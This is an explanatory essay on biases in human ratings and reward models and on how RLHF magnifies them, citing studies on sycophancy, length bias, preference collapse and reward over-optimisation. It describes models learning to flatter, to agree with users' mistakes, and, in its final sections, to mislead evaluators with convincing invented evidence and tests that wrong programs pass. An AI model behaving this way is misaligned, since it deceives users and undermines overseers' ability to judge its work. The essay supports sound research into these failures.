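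In belief bias, people judge whether an argument is logical by whether they already believe its conclusion. Fine-tuning brought this bias out in the models, but the base model largely determined its direction. On one test, both base models scored close to zero (0.04 for OLMo and −0.03 for T5), while their standard fine-tuned versions scored −0.32 and 0.50. After the fine-tuning demonstrations were swapped, most models based on OLMo still had negative scores and most based on T5 still had positive ones.

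The experiment can't trace these biases to particular human texts. OLMo and T5 differ in architecture as well as training data, so an effect of the base model could come from either. Itzhak and colleagues also used a form of fine-tuning that trains only a small set of added parameters, which might have limited the effect of the demonstrations. But the Llama 2 and Mistral models had full fine-tuning, so this can't be the whole explanation.

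### Same preferences, different values

Reward models are meant to represent what raters prefer, but developers build them from language models. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) found that a reward model keeps some of the leanings of the language model it was built from.

An earlier study by some of the same researchers used reward models to score one-word answers to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Variants of "Love" scored highest with a reward model built on Google's Gemma, and variants of "Freedom" with one built on Meta's Llama, although the same developer had trained both on the same preference data.

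To test whether this pattern was general, Christian and colleagues examined ten leading reward models, some based on Gemma and some on Llama. They used psychologists' word lists for two broad kinds of value. *Agency* covers individual achievement, with words such as "success" and "skills", and *communion* covers relationships, with words such as "love" and "friends". Each reward model scored the words as answers to 54 versions of the question, half about the best thing and half about the worst. The researchers then compared the typical rank of each kind of word.

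For the positive questions, the Llama reward models ranked agency words higher as answers than the Gemma ones did, and communion words lower. The pattern reversed for the negative questions, as expected if the scores reflect values and not just word frequency. The differences were medium-sized. Communion words were common among both groups' ten top-scoring tokens, averaging 5 per Gemma model and 3.67 per Llama model, but agency words appeared only in the Llama models' top ten, averaging 2.33.

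Christian and colleagues found the same split in the probabilities that the Gemma and Llama language models give to these words, both before and after instruction tuning. They also compared the models with the help of the RLHF objective described earlier. The model that maximises that objective satisfies

π(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β)

Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

r(x, y) = β · log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) + a term that depends only on x

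For any two language models, there is therefore a reward that would turn the first into the second. The researchers calculated the reward for turning Gemma into Llama, weighting each token by its average probability in the two models so that tokens neither would produce didn't dominate. For the question about the greatest thing ever, with the smaller Gemma and Llama models, "Freedom" ranked first out of 85,517 shared tokens and "Love" ranked second to last, just ahead of a formatting symbol. Across 21 pairings of Gemma and Llama models of different sizes, "Freedom" always scored above "Love", and the gap mostly grew with model size.

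To find out how much preference data it takes to override the base model, the researchers trained their own reward models from small Gemma and Llama models, using identical data and training settings. With about 77,000 preference pairs, the gap between the two narrowed over the first third of training and then levelled off. In further runs on a different dataset, with 13,000 to 106,000 pairs, more data reduced the gap, and it took roughly 100,000 pairs or more to close it.

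That figure applies to two base models and two kinds of value. A reward model based on Alibaba's Qwen leaned towards communion even more than Gemma's, and it still differed from the others after training on 100,000 pairs. Two reward models from another team still differed strikingly after more than 630,000 pairs, but that team's method deliberately preserves some of the base model's abilities and may preserve its leanings too.

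A plausible explanation is that preference data provides little information about most of the answers a reward model has to score. The Bradley-Terry loss depends only on the pairs in the dataset, and few of those would involve a choice between love and freedom. For other answers, the score depends on how the reward model generalises, and the reward model starts with the base model's associations.

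The two reward models are supposed to predict the same people's choices, so where they disagree, at least one predicts those choices incorrectly, even if it's debatable whether preferring freedom over love is itself an error. A company that noticed such a leaning in its chatbot might blame its raters and hire new ones, but this would have little effect.

Developers can also mistakenly blame pretraining text for a problem that arose mostly during RLHF. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) measured how often a model made explicitly positive claims when it had no information about whether they were true. The rate was 20.9% before RLHF and 84.5% after. When the information was negative, the rate rose from 11.8% to 67.9%. To find the origin of a bias, a developer has to change one training stage while holding the others fixed, as Itzhak and Christian and their colleagues did.

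### Small errors in long tasks

*Behaviour cloning* trains a system to copy a demonstrator's action in each situation. This causes trouble in tasks like driving, because each movement of the wheel changes what the driver sees next. Mislabelling one mushroom photograph, by contrast, has no effect on the next photograph.

Suppose a company records a careful driver who always stays in the middle of the lane, and trains a car to copy the steering. The car makes a small error and drifts towards the verge. The recordings contain no views from there, so the car's next action is partly a guess, and it may drift further. The driver's skill contributes to the problem, because a driver who always stays in the middle doesn't show how to steer back to it.

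Ross and Bagnell showed in 2010 that the total error can grow with the square of the task's length. Let ε be the chance of an error at each step while the car is in familiar situations, and let T be the number of steps. If the car recovers from each error immediately, it spends about εT steps off course. In the worst case it never recovers, so an error at step t costs all the steps from t to T. Adding up these costs gives approximately

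ε · (T + (T − 1) + … + 1) ≈ εT² / 2

as long as εT is small. With an error chance of one in a thousand, the expected number of steps off course is:

| Steps in the drive | Car recovers immediately | Car never recovers |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | 4.9 |
| 200 | 0.2 | 18.8 |
| 400 | 0.4 | 70.5 |

Doubling the length doubles the loss in the middle column but nearly quadruples it in the last one. More recordings of perfect driving would reduce ε, but they wouldn't show the car what to do if it ended up on the verge.

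In 2011, Ross, Gordon and Bagnell proposed a remedy called DAgger, short for dataset aggregation. The developer trains a first version of the system on the recordings and lets it drive. The human then reviews the situations it got into and marks what they would have done in each. The developer adds these answers to the data, retrains the system and repeats the process. The training data now includes situations that the system's own mistakes lead to, so it can learn to recover from them.

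With DAgger, the error grows roughly in proportion to T if the demonstrator could recover from any single mistake with limited harm. It helps much less if one mistake is fatal, such as driving off a cliff. DAgger also requires letting an unreliable car drive during training, and it requires more work from the human, who has to be available throughout and judge the right steering angle without feeling the car respond.

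More recent theory shows that plain behaviour cloning can do better than the quadratic formula suggests. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024) analyses a learner that minimises log loss, the same cross-entropy that trains language models on demonstrations, where older analyses counted mismatched actions. It assumes that the demonstrator always does the same thing in the same situation. With n complete demonstrations and a list of N candidate rules that includes the demonstrator's own, the result is

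D² ≤ 2 · log(N / δ) / n

D² is the squared Hellinger distance, which measures how much the learner's complete runs differ from the demonstrator's, and δ is the chance that the bound fails. The length of the task doesn't appear in the bound. For a demonstrator who never varies, D² is also an upper limit on the chance that the learner departs from the demonstrator's actions at any point. With a million candidate rules, a thousand demonstrations and δ = 0.05, that chance is at most about 3.4%, whether the drive has 100 steps or 400. Even if the car never recovered, it would lose at most 3.4% of its steps on average, so the limit on the loss grows in proportion to the drive's length and not its square.

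The table shows worse results because it keeps the learner's error per step, ε, fixed as drives get longer. But a longer demonstration also contains more examples of the same steering rule, so this error should fall. This advantage disappears if each stage of the task needs its own rule, because the number of candidate rules then grows as the task gets longer. Human demonstrators also rarely meet the consistency assumption, since a driver takes the same bend slightly differently each day.

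## What do human ratings reward besides quality?

A preference comparison records which of two replies a rater chose, but not why. Suppose a rater prefers a 300-word answer about removing a wine stain to a 100-word one. The longer answer may contain a useful extra step, or it may only look more thorough. Either way, the reward model's scores for long answers go up. Researchers have to compare equally good replies of different lengths to find out whether length itself raises the score.

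Separating quality from the other things ratings reward requires an independent measure of quality, so much of the evidence comes from questions with known answers, such as school mathematics. Much of it also comes from testing reward models instead of raters, because a reward model can score thousands of specially written replies at little cost. A reward model's bias may come from its raters, but it can also come from the base model, like the leanings towards "love" and "freedom" described earlier.

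### Length and eloquence

Researchers have often studied length and formatting biases, partly because the words and bullet points in a preference dataset are easy to count. Other biases are harder to study. According to *BA-DPO* (2026), no known public preference dataset both identifies the annotators and contains replies with markers of gender or race. In the paper's experiments on MultiPref, a dataset with real annotators, every language model tested took up the annotators' shared biases about length and formatting when trained by direct preference optimisation.

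*One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested how length affects the scores given by five reward models, separately from correctness. Four of the models are recent and score between 70% and 89% on RewardBench 2, a standard test of reward models. The fifth, an older model built on DeBERTa, scores 26%. For each of a set of school mathematics problems, the researchers prepared a correct solution (171 words on average), a wrong solution of about the same length, and a padded version of the correct solution (477 words). An unbiased reward model would score the correct solution above the wrong one equally often with or without the padding.

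The DeBERTa model scored the short correct solution above the wrong one 49.5% of the time, which is about chance. When the correct solution was padded, this rose to 83.7%. The model's scores on these problems apparently depended on length rather than correctness. The four newer models had the opposite bias. One from the Allen Institute for AI fell from 81.2% to 56.2% when the correct solution was padded. Developers had curated these models' training data to remove the preference for long answers, and Fein and colleagues conclude that such efforts can overcorrect. A small language model wrote the padding, so mistakes it introduced may explain part of the drop.

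On RewardBench 2, all five reward models tended to score longer replies higher, with correlations between length and score of 0.27 to 0.61. Those correlations alone would have given the wrong impression of the newer models. Longer replies in that test may often be better, or the bias may differ between mathematics and other subjects, and we can't tell which from the correlations alone.

Eloquence is harder to vary without changing anything else. *SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2024) instead used regression on 160,800 comparisons that Anthropic had collected to train AI assistants. GPT-4 Turbo marked each reply for helpfulness and harmlessness, the qualities the dataset was meant to teach, and for 17 other features, including eloquence and positive sentiment. The regression estimated how many points each feature added to a reward model's score when the other features stayed the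 same.

Harmlessness added 2.09 points and eloquence added 0.81, on a scale that ran from about −8.5 to 6.2. An earlier version of the reward model, which had not trained on Anthropic's comparisons, gave eloquence 1.40 points and took 0.85 points off for harmlessness. So training on those comparisons taught the model to reward harmlessness and shrank its bonus for eloquence. However, if eloquent replies are also better in some way that the 19 features don't measure, the regression's estimate for eloquence will wrongly include that difference.

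### Agreement and confidence

*Sycophancy* is a chatbot's tendency to tell users what they already believe. According to Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk's summary, Sharma and colleagues analysed existing human comparisons and found that raters were more likely to prefer a reply that matched the user's views. This is evidence about people's choices, not just about reward models. But users are often right, so agreeing with them is not always a fault.

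Fein and colleagues therefore looked at cases where the user was wrong. They took multiple-choice questions on which a reward model already gave the correct option its highest score, added a line in which the user suggested a wrong answer, and checked whether the model now favoured that answer. Any switch was due to the suggestion. The reward models switched on 24% to 63% of the questions, depending on the model.

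When the user suggested the correct answer, four of the reward models favoured it between 84% and 99.6% of the time. The DeBERTa model did so only 60% of the time, slightly less often than it favoured a wrong suggestion.

The same researchers tested the effect of confidence by rewriting "The answer is 12" as "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is 12". A user might reasonably prefer the first version if the answer is right. But a hedged correct answer should still score higher than a confident wrong one, and if both answers are wrong, the hedged one should win because it is less misleading.

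The reward models mostly failed both tests. The highest-ranked of the five, a Skywork model built on Llama, scored a hedged correct answer above a plain wrong one on only 26.5% of the multiple-choice mathematics questions. When both answers were wrong, it scored the hedged one higher 0.7% of the time. The bias varied a lot between subjects. On one set of factual questions, the Allen Institute model favoured the hedged wrong answer 63% of the time.

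The table gives Fein and colleagues' results for length, hedging and agreement. The hedging column shows the average drop in accuracy across four benchmarks when the correct answer contains a hedge.

| Reward model | Correct beats wrong: short solution | Correct beats wrong: padded solution | Accuracy lost to a hedge | Favours the user's wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 50% | 84% | 9 points | 63% |
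| Allen Institute, Llama 8B | 81% | 56% | 23 points | 58% |
| Skywork, Llama 8B | 75% | 68% | 27 points | 31% |
| Skywork, Qwen 8B | 85% | 71% | 23 points | 24% |
| Skywork, Qwen 0.6B | 79% | 68% | 31 points | 43% |

Better reward models are less biased only in some respects. The newer ones are less sycophantic than the DeBERTa model, but a hedge lowers their accuracy more. That may be partly because the DeBERTa model was already close to guessing and had little accuracy to lose.

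Human raters' preferences don't account for all of these numbers. The two Skywork models with 8 billion parameters went through the same training pipeline, but they differ in how often they favour a user's wrong answer (31% and 24%), probably because of their base models. Fein and colleagues tested only questions with checkable answers, so it is unclear how large the same biases are when a user wants advice or an essay.

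Besides the known problems of length bias, overconfidence and sycophancy, Fein and colleagues report that reward models' scores depend on where the correct option appears in a list, a bias that earlier work had not examined in these models. The Skywork Llama model's accuracy varied across the four positions with a standard deviation of 0.8 points on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and 7.6 points on mathematics. For the DeBERTa model, the standard deviation on mathematics was 27.7 points. The options are listed in the user's question, so this result doesn't show that human raters favour whichever reply they read first.

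Fein and colleagues reduced the biases of length, hedging and position with a simple correction to the reward model's internal activity, but sycophancy was harder to correct. Reducing agreement with wrong suggestions tended to reduce agreement with correct ones too.

### Familiar phrasing

Many chatbots asked for a joke about coffee repeatedly give the one about the cup that went to the police because it got mugged. In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) attribute part of this sameness to *typicality bias*, raters' tendency to prefer text close to what people usually write. Psychologists have found that people come to like things they have encountered before, and that they judge statements to be truer and of higher quality when they are easy to process.

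To test for this bias, the researchers needed a measure of how typical a reply is. They used the probability that a base model gives it, since base models have had no training on ratings. They then assumed that raters score replies as follows:

r(x, y) = r_true(x, y) + α · log π_ref(y | x) + ε(x)

Here r_true is how useful reply y really is for prompt x, π_ref(y | x) is the base model's probability for the reply, and ε(x) is noise that depends only on the prompt. The number α measures the bias toward familiar replies. If α is positive, the more typical of two equally useful replies gets the higher score.

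Putting these scores into the Bradley-Terry model gives a prediction about pairs, in which ε(x) cancels out if both replies answer the same prompt:

log-odds that A is rated above B = [r_true(A) − r_true(B)] + α · [ℓ(A) − ℓ(B)]

In the test, ℓ is the average log probability per token, so a reply doesn't count as atypical just because it's long. If the two replies are equally useful, the first bracket is zero. Logistic regression, a standard method for predicting an outcome with two possible values, can then estimate α from the second bracket.

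*Verbalized Sampling* applies this to HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated each reply for correctness and overall helpfulness. The researchers took 6,874 pairs of replies with the same prompt and correctness rating, and used the difference in typicality to predict which reply had the higher helpfulness rating. α was 0.57 when they measured typicality with Llama 3.1 405B Base, and 0.65 with GLM 4.5 Base, which is from another developer. The standard error was 0.07 in both cases, so chance is a very unlikely explanation.

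If one reply is more typical than the other by one standard deviation, its odds of getting the higher rating are 1.42 to 1 with the first base model and 1.47 to 1 with the second. These odds equal probabilities of 59% and 60%, compared with 50% for an unbiased rater. Going from one standard deviation less typical to one standard deviation more typical raises the probability by 17 to 19 percentage points. From these figures, one standard deviation works out at about 0.6 in average log probability, which is roughly the difference between replies whose tokens have typical probabilities of 20% and 11%.

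The researchers also ran the regression on all 28,283 pairs, including those with different correctness ratings, adding the difference in correctness as a variable. The estimates of α fell to 0.46 and 0.49 but stayed well above zero, so typicality still helps predict which reply people rate as more helpful after accounting for correctness.

Some of this may not be bias. Two replies can be equally correct while one is clumsy or hard to follow. A base model will tend to assign the clumsy one a lower probability, and raters are right to call it less helpful. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) cites evidence that text sampled to be improbable is often incoherent, and that quality falls for both very probable and very improbable text. Since the pairs were matched only on correctness, α probably includes some real differences in clarity, and the bias may be smaller than 0.57. A test that also matched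 the replies on clarity would give a better estimate.

A supplementary test covers more datasets but separates familiarity from quality less well. The researchers checked how often five base models gave the higher probability to the reply that had won each comparison. The rate ranged from about 52% to 56% on summaries compared by people, and from 56% to 61% on HelpSteer2, which also uses human ratings. The models may beat chance partly because they give higher probabilities to correct text. The other two datasets took some or all of their labels from AI systems, so they are weaker evidence of what people prefer.

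Familiarity matters most when several replies are about equally good. A small preference for familiar wording may decide which of two coffee jokes a rater chooses, but it won't outweigh the difference between a correct sum and a wrong one.

The second new bias in Fein and colleagues' study also concerns familiar wording, specifically wording typical of a particular language model. For each of 4,800 replies, they compared the probability assigned by one language model with the median from nine others. Text to which every model assigns a high probability gets no advantage on this measure, so a high value means that the reply is unusually close to one model's style.

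All five reward models' scores depended slightly on this measure. The correlations averaged about 0.1 in absolute value across the ten language models, or around 1% of the variation in how the replies ranked. For individual language models they reached 0.2 to 0.4, or 4% to 16%. Many public preference datasets contain a lot of text from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, so reward models may have learned to give higher scores to styles common among the winning replies. If so, more careful raters would not help much, and developers would need replies from a wider range of models.

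### Mistakes and differences of taste

A rater's mistake and a rater's taste look the same in a preference dataset.

In *How Reliable Is Human Feedback For Aligning Large Language Models?*, Yeh, Tao and colleagues (2024) first had eight leading reward models judge the same pairs of replies as the human raters in Anthropic's comparisons. All eight models disagreed with the human label on 7% of the pairs, and five to seven disagreed on another 19%. In one pair, a user asked what to buy a dog for Christmas, and the rater preferred a reply that suggested asking the dog over one that suggested a bed and toys.

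Reward models have biases of their own, so their disagreement with a label doesn't prove the label wrong. Yeh and colleagues therefore asked three people to judge 160 of the pairs again and explain their reasoning. Unlike the original raters, these annotators could also say that both replies were good or both were bad.

The researchers then sorted the unreliable labels by cause. Where all eight reward models and most of the new annotators contradicted the label, 64% of the labels were plain mistakes, compared with 2% where the three annotators disagreed with one another. Of the disagreements among annotators, 37% came from different thresholds for what counted as good enough, 29% from different criteria, and 28% from cases where the best answer depended on the user's tastes. The samples were small, with 40 pairs at each level of agreement between label and reward models, and the researchers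 had to judge which cause applied to each case.

If the pattern holds more widely, discarding every comparison on which raters disagreed would eliminate few mistakes, as with the mushroom photographs, and would lose much of the evidence about what different people want. Looking for labels that almost everyone else rejected made the mistakes easier to find, though this can't reveal a misconception that most people share.

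Some labels were unreliable because the raters had no good option. The new annotators often judged both replies bad, particularly in the harmlessness part of the dataset. In 39% of the cases that most annotators called bad, both replies contained harmful suggestions, and in 36% both were false or irrelevant. The original task still made raters choose a winner, and the Bradley-Terry model treats that choice like any other preference.

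Combining honest preferences can also give a result that most raters would reject. Suppose 100 raters compare three replies about repairing a punctured bicycle tyre: a full guide, a short summary and a single sentence. Fifty-five want detail and rank the guide first, the summary second and the sentence last. The other 45 want something quick and rank the summary first, the sentence second and the guide last.

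| Comparison | Result |
|---|---|
| Guide against summary | guide wins, 55 to 45 |
| Guide against sentence | guide wins, 55 to 45 |
| Summary against sentence | summary wins, 100 to 0 |

Most raters prefer the guide to each of the other two replies. But if every rater judges every pair, the summary wins 145 comparisons, the guide 110 and the single sentence 45, so a Bradley-Terry reward model gives the summary the highest score. If the single sentence had been left out, the guide would have scored highest. The winner therefore depends on which other replies were included, even though no rater made a mistake.

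This way of adding up wins is called the *Borda count*, after an 18th-century voting method. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (Skobelev, Fithian and Han, 2026) cites a 2024 result by Siththaranjan and colleagues that preference learning implicitly uses the Borda count when raters judge by different criteria. Some people defend the method because it takes into account that nobody ranked the summary last. But a developer who fits a reward model has chosen a voting rule, perhaps without realising it.

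One alternative is to treat disagreement as information. In the bicycle example, a system with information about the two groups could ask the user how much detail they wanted, whereas a single score for each reply hides that the groups exist. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk describe several proposals of this kind. Plank argued that developers should often treat variation between annotators as a signal instead of noise. Gordon and colleagues proposed "jury learning", which keeps dissenting views instead of replacing them with a majority verdict. Davani and colleagues found that models which preserve individual annotators' judgements can outperform models trained on majority votes, at least on subjective tasks.

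Developers who keep every judgement also keep the raters' mistakes. In Sap and colleagues' experiment with tweets, for example, some of the apparent differences in taste probably arose because raters didn't know the author's dialect. It seems sensible to correct such misunderstandings before treating the remaining differences as differences in values. To do this, developers would need to collect several ratings per item and record who gave them and, ideally, why.

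### Raters and their working conditions

The people who supply ratings are rarely representative of the people who will use the system. According to Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk's summary, Santy and colleagues found that language datasets and models align disproportionately with the views of Western, white, college-educated and younger people. When tastes differ between groups, a reward model trained on such ratings can predict its raters' preferences accurately and still serve other users badly.

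There is less evidence on how working conditions change ratings. *Bias in the Loop* (2025) studied a related task, in which people checked and corrected suggestions from an AI system. Finding an error created extra work, and annotators showed a weak tendency to under-report errors. Those with a favourable view of AI left more errors in place, while those with a negative view made more corrections, including more to suggestions that were already right. This comparison covers only the minority of annotators who answered a survey about their attitudes. Extra pay for the best performers made no meaningful difference.

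These results make it plausible that raters also take shortcuts in preference comparisons, for example by choosing the reply that looks more thorough instead of checking both. But the incentive is different, because choosing one reply takes no more effort than choosing the other. Raters save effort by reading less carefully, which could add random errors or a shared bias towards length and confident tone.

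Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk's hypothesis about strain is still a proposal. They suggest that raters might carry strain over from content moderation, if the same company moves them between moderation and rating, or that comparing replies might itself expose them to distressing material. Most public evidence of psychological strain among annotators comes from moderation and safety labelling, and much less comes from people who compare chatbot replies.

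Existing preference datasets are also poorly suited to testing the idea. They often include timestamps but don't reliably identify the rater, and they usually leave out workload, breaks and what the rater had read beforehand. A company that kept these records could show raters some of the same pairs at the start and end of a shift. Random changes in their choices would suggest that fatigue adds noise, while a consistent move towards longer or more agreeable replies would suggest that it adds bias.

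## How far does training magnify a bias in the ratings?

Suppose a customer asks a chatbot for an opinion on a business plan. Two replies give the same advice, but one also flatters the customer, and raters choose that one 55% of the time. RLHF can turn this slight preference into a model that flatters almost everyone. Training moves probability towards whatever scores higher rather than copying the raters' choices in proportion, so a small bonus for flattery can decide between replies that are otherwise equal.

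### From a slight preference to a habit

For a single prompt, RLHF maximises

sum over y of π(y) · [r(y) − β · log(π(y) / π_ref(y))]

where π_ref is again the starting model and β the price of moving away from it. The solution is the formula behind Christian and colleagues' comparison of Gemma and Llama:

π*(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(r(y) / β) / Z

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to one. To check this, solve the formula for r(y) and substitute it into the objective, which becomes

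β · log Z − β · KL(π ‖ π*)

Training can't change Z. The KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when π and π* are the same, so the objective is highest when the model's probabilities are π*.

Suppose flattery adds a bonus b to a reply's score and makes no other difference. Training then multiplies the odds of flattery by exp(b/β), as we can see by comparing π* for a flattering reply and a plain one. In the Bradley-Terry model, if raters prefer the flattering reply 55% to 45%, b is log(55/45), or about 0.2. The table shows how often the trained model flatters for different values of β and different rates of flattery in the starting model.

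| β | Odds of flattery multiply by | Starting from 20% | Starting from 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 | 23% | 1.2% |
| 0.2 | 2.7 | 40% | 2.7% |
| 0.1 | 7.4 | 65% | 7% |
| 0.05 | 55 | 93% | 36% |
| 0.02 | 22,000 | over 99.9% | 99.6% |

The raters' preference is the same in every row, and only β, which the developer chooses, changes. At β = 1, a model that started out flattering half the time would end at 55%, matching the raters' preference. At smaller values of β, it would end above 55%. The size of β means little on its own, because doubling every score has the same effect as halving β.

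Training magnifies a preference for real quality just as much. If raters recognize empty praise and choose the plain reply 55% of the time, training at β = 0.1 cuts the share of flattering replies from 20% to 3%. Only the net difference in score matters, so a bias has most influence where replies are about equally good, or where raters can't tell which is better.

The KL penalty protects little against habits that the starting model already has. A model that flatters in 20% of its replies could come to flatter in all of them with a KL divergence from the starting model of only log 5, or about 1.6 nats. Sampling 16 replies and keeping the highest-scoring one produces a slightly larger divergence, about 1.8 nats.

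### Agreement with users' mistakes

In practice, replies differ in more ways than a single fixed bonus. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derived the general result for when a user states a false belief. In the notation used here, training multiplies the odds of agreement by the average of exp(r/β) over the starting model's agreeing replies, divided by the same average over its correcting replies.

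When β is large, the ratio depends on which kind of reply has the higher average score. When β is small, it depends mostly on the few highest-scoring replies, and the direction can reverse. Suppose every correcting reply scores 0.1, while 99% of agreeing replies score 0 and 1% are so charming that they score 1. Agreeing replies have a lower average score, and at β = 1 training slightly reduces agreement, from 20% to 19%. At β = 0.1 it raises agreement to 95%, almost all of it in the charming style. A developer who compared only the average scores would expect agreement to fall.

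A reward model can also score correction higher on average when raters prefer agreement in most comparisons. Shapira and colleagues proved that, with unlimited data and choices that fit the Bradley-Terry model, the reward model favours agreement overall only if the average log-odds of an agreeing reply beating a correcting one is positive. If agreement wins 55 to 45 in nine pairs out of ten but loses 95 to 5 in the tenth, the average is −0.11, so the reward model favours correction.

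The researchers tested whether real reward models favor agreeing with the user over correcting a mistake. They took questions with known answers and added either a wrong suggestion from the user or a challenge to the model's first answer. For each prompt, they generated 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, then scored them with public reward models. The agreeing replies had the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts.

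They then had a model write several replies to each prompt and kept the one with the highest score. Choosing from more replies made the result more sycophantic on prompts where agreement had scored higher, and less sycophantic on prompts where correction had. The researchers had measured those scores on replies from a different model, so the scores predicted the effect in a model they weren't measured on. But the replies used to measure them were written under explicit instructions to agree or to correct, and the share of prompts that reward agreement could differ for replies written without such instructions.

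Optimisation therefore made the model more truthful on most prompts and less truthful on a large minority. The net effect also depends on how much the model's behaviour changes on each prompt. In the same study, a model was more sycophantic overall after RLHF than before.

### Preference collapse

A model can end up biased even when the ratings are unbiased. Suppose half of people prefer a concert for a free evening and half prefer the cinema, but the starting model suggests the cinema 99 times out of 100. A reward model that captures these preferences exactly gives both suggestions the same score, so RLHF leaves the model's suggestions at 99 to 1.

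In *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) call the extreme form of this *preference collapse*, in which the trained model virtually ignores a minority preference even though the reward model represents it perfectly. This happens because the π_ref term in the solution carries the starting model's imbalance into the trained model. At β = 1, the trained model matches people's preferences only if the starting model gave equal probability to the responses being compared.

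Lowering β gives people's preferences more weight, but lowering it too far exaggerates them. If 60% of people prefer the concert, the trained model suggests it 1.5% of the time at β = 1, 37% at β = 0.1 and 97% at β = 0.05. A value of about 0.08 would give the correct 60%, but a prompt for which the model had a different split before training would need a different value.

Xiao and colleagues compared pairs of randomly generated replies to the same prompt. They found that the starting versions of Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B often gave nearly all the probability to one reply, while the reward models' preferences were more even. This overstates how one-sided the models' opinions are. The researchers point out that the probability of a text falls steeply with its length, so a long reply can get almost none of the probability when compared with a short one. A model can also express the same opinion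 in a huge number of ways, so comparing two exact wordings doesn't show how often it expresses each opinion.

Their remedy replaces the KL penalty with a reward for variety, so that the model's probabilities match the reward model's preferences regardless of the starting model. Used alone, this made OPT-1.3B produce near-gibberish, because it removed the tie to the starting model that had kept the text fluent. Applying the remedy only to replies to which the starting model assigns a reasonably high probability kept the text readable, and brought the two models 29% and 41% closer to the reward model's preferences than standard RLHF did.

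Whether collapse is a fault depends on the question. If 60% of raters correctly say that a mushroom is poisonous, a model should give that answer every time, and sharpening removes random error, as a majority vote does. But if 60% of people prefer concerts, sharpening removes a legitimate minority taste. The reward model's scores are the same in both cases, so training sharpens both in the same way.

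### Over-optimisation

Reward models also make mistakes of their own, because they learn from a limited number of comparisons. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao and colleagues (2022) measured what happens when training exploits these mistakes. They used a "gold" reward model in place of human raters, trained a second reward model on its choices, and optimised a language model against the second one. They could then score the language model's outputs with the gold model at every stage.

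The gold score first rose and then fell. For reinforcement learning it followed the formula

gold score = d · (a − c · log d)

where the starting model scores zero, d is the square root of the KL divergence from it, and a and c are constants that depend on the reward model's size and data. Setting the derivative to zero puts the peak at d = exp(a/c − 1), and the gain is back to zero at d = exp(a/c). All the improvement has therefore gone by the time d is about 2.7 times its value at the peak, or the KL divergence 7.4 times. Adding a KL penalty didn't measurably improve the gold score that a model could reach at a given distance from the start.

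Rafailov and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found the same pattern in methods that train directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model. They used GPT-4's judgements to measure quality, and the same formula fit the results. Correcting for length did not fix the problem and may have made it worse, so a preference for long replies can't be the only cause.

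Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how the safe distance depends on the amount of data. In their theory, the best achievable improvement grows roughly as

√(min(log M, K))

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence that the developer allows. If K is well below log M, the developer wastes some of the data, and if it is well above, the model starts to exploit the reward model's mistakes. They tested the formula with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, much smaller reward models and up to 300,000 comparisons, and it explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the results.

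Because of the logarithm, extra data helps slowly. Going from 3,000 comparisons to 300,000 raises √(log M) by only about 25%. Random noise in the comparisons did not change the shape of the law, which agrees with the label-noise results for classifiers.

These experiments treat the gold model's scores as the truth, so they can't measure a bias that raters share. If the gold model scored flattery highly, a model that learned to flatter would get a rising gold score. The falling part of the curve comes from the reward model's failure to predict the gold model's scores. A developer who relies on human ratings to detect over-optimisation would see that failure but could miss the raters' own mistakes.

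### Do people accept more wrong answers?

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether RLHF exploits the mistakes of real people, using two tasks with known answers. In one, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long story and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program to solve a given problem.

The researchers trained the question-answering model with two reward models, one trained on people's judgements of similar arguments and the other on general comparisons of chatbots. For programming, they rewarded passing the two easiest tests in the dataset, because a pilot study had shown that evaluators mostly ran a few simple tests.

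Thirty-five people then judged the answers and 10 students judged the programs, with 250 questions per task. Evaluators had three minutes for an answer and ten for a program, earned more when they judged correctly, and didn't know whether an output came from before or after RLHF. Training barely changed how often the models were right, but evaluators approved of their outputs 6 to 14 percentage points more often.

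| Task and reward | Judgements that were wrong, before and after RLHF | Wrong outputs accepted, before and after RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward | 43% → 59% | 41% → 65% |
| Questions, general reward | 41% → 48% | 47% → 70% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | 31% → 46% | 30% → 48% |

Evaluators made at least as much effort after RLHF as before. They used the full three minutes on answers from both stages, and spent slightly longer on programs written after RLHF. The later answers contained more convincing invented evidence and fewer obvious contradictions. The later programs were harder to read, and wrong ones often passed every test the evaluators thought to write.

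Wen and colleagues also trained models with a reward for true correctness. These models became more accurate, and the rise in accepted errors was much smaller. This suggests that the flawed reward, rather than reinforcement learning itself, caused the effect.

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later disputed how much the experiment shows about ordinary RLHF. They examined the code and found that the question-answering model was given only the beginning of each story during RLHF. By GPT-4o's estimate, that wasn't enough to determine the answer in about 86% to 88% of cases. The reward models were given none of the story. Because the question-answering model could rarely work out the right answer and the reward models couldn't recognise it, training could teach the model little except how to sound right.

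They repeated the version with the general reward model, using a newer language model, full stories and step-by-step reasoning. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during RLHF. When they shortened the stories again and withheld them from the reward model, accuracy stayed close to chance, though it no longer fell as the reward rose. Most of the gain therefore came from the full information, while the newer model or its reasoning stopped the decline.

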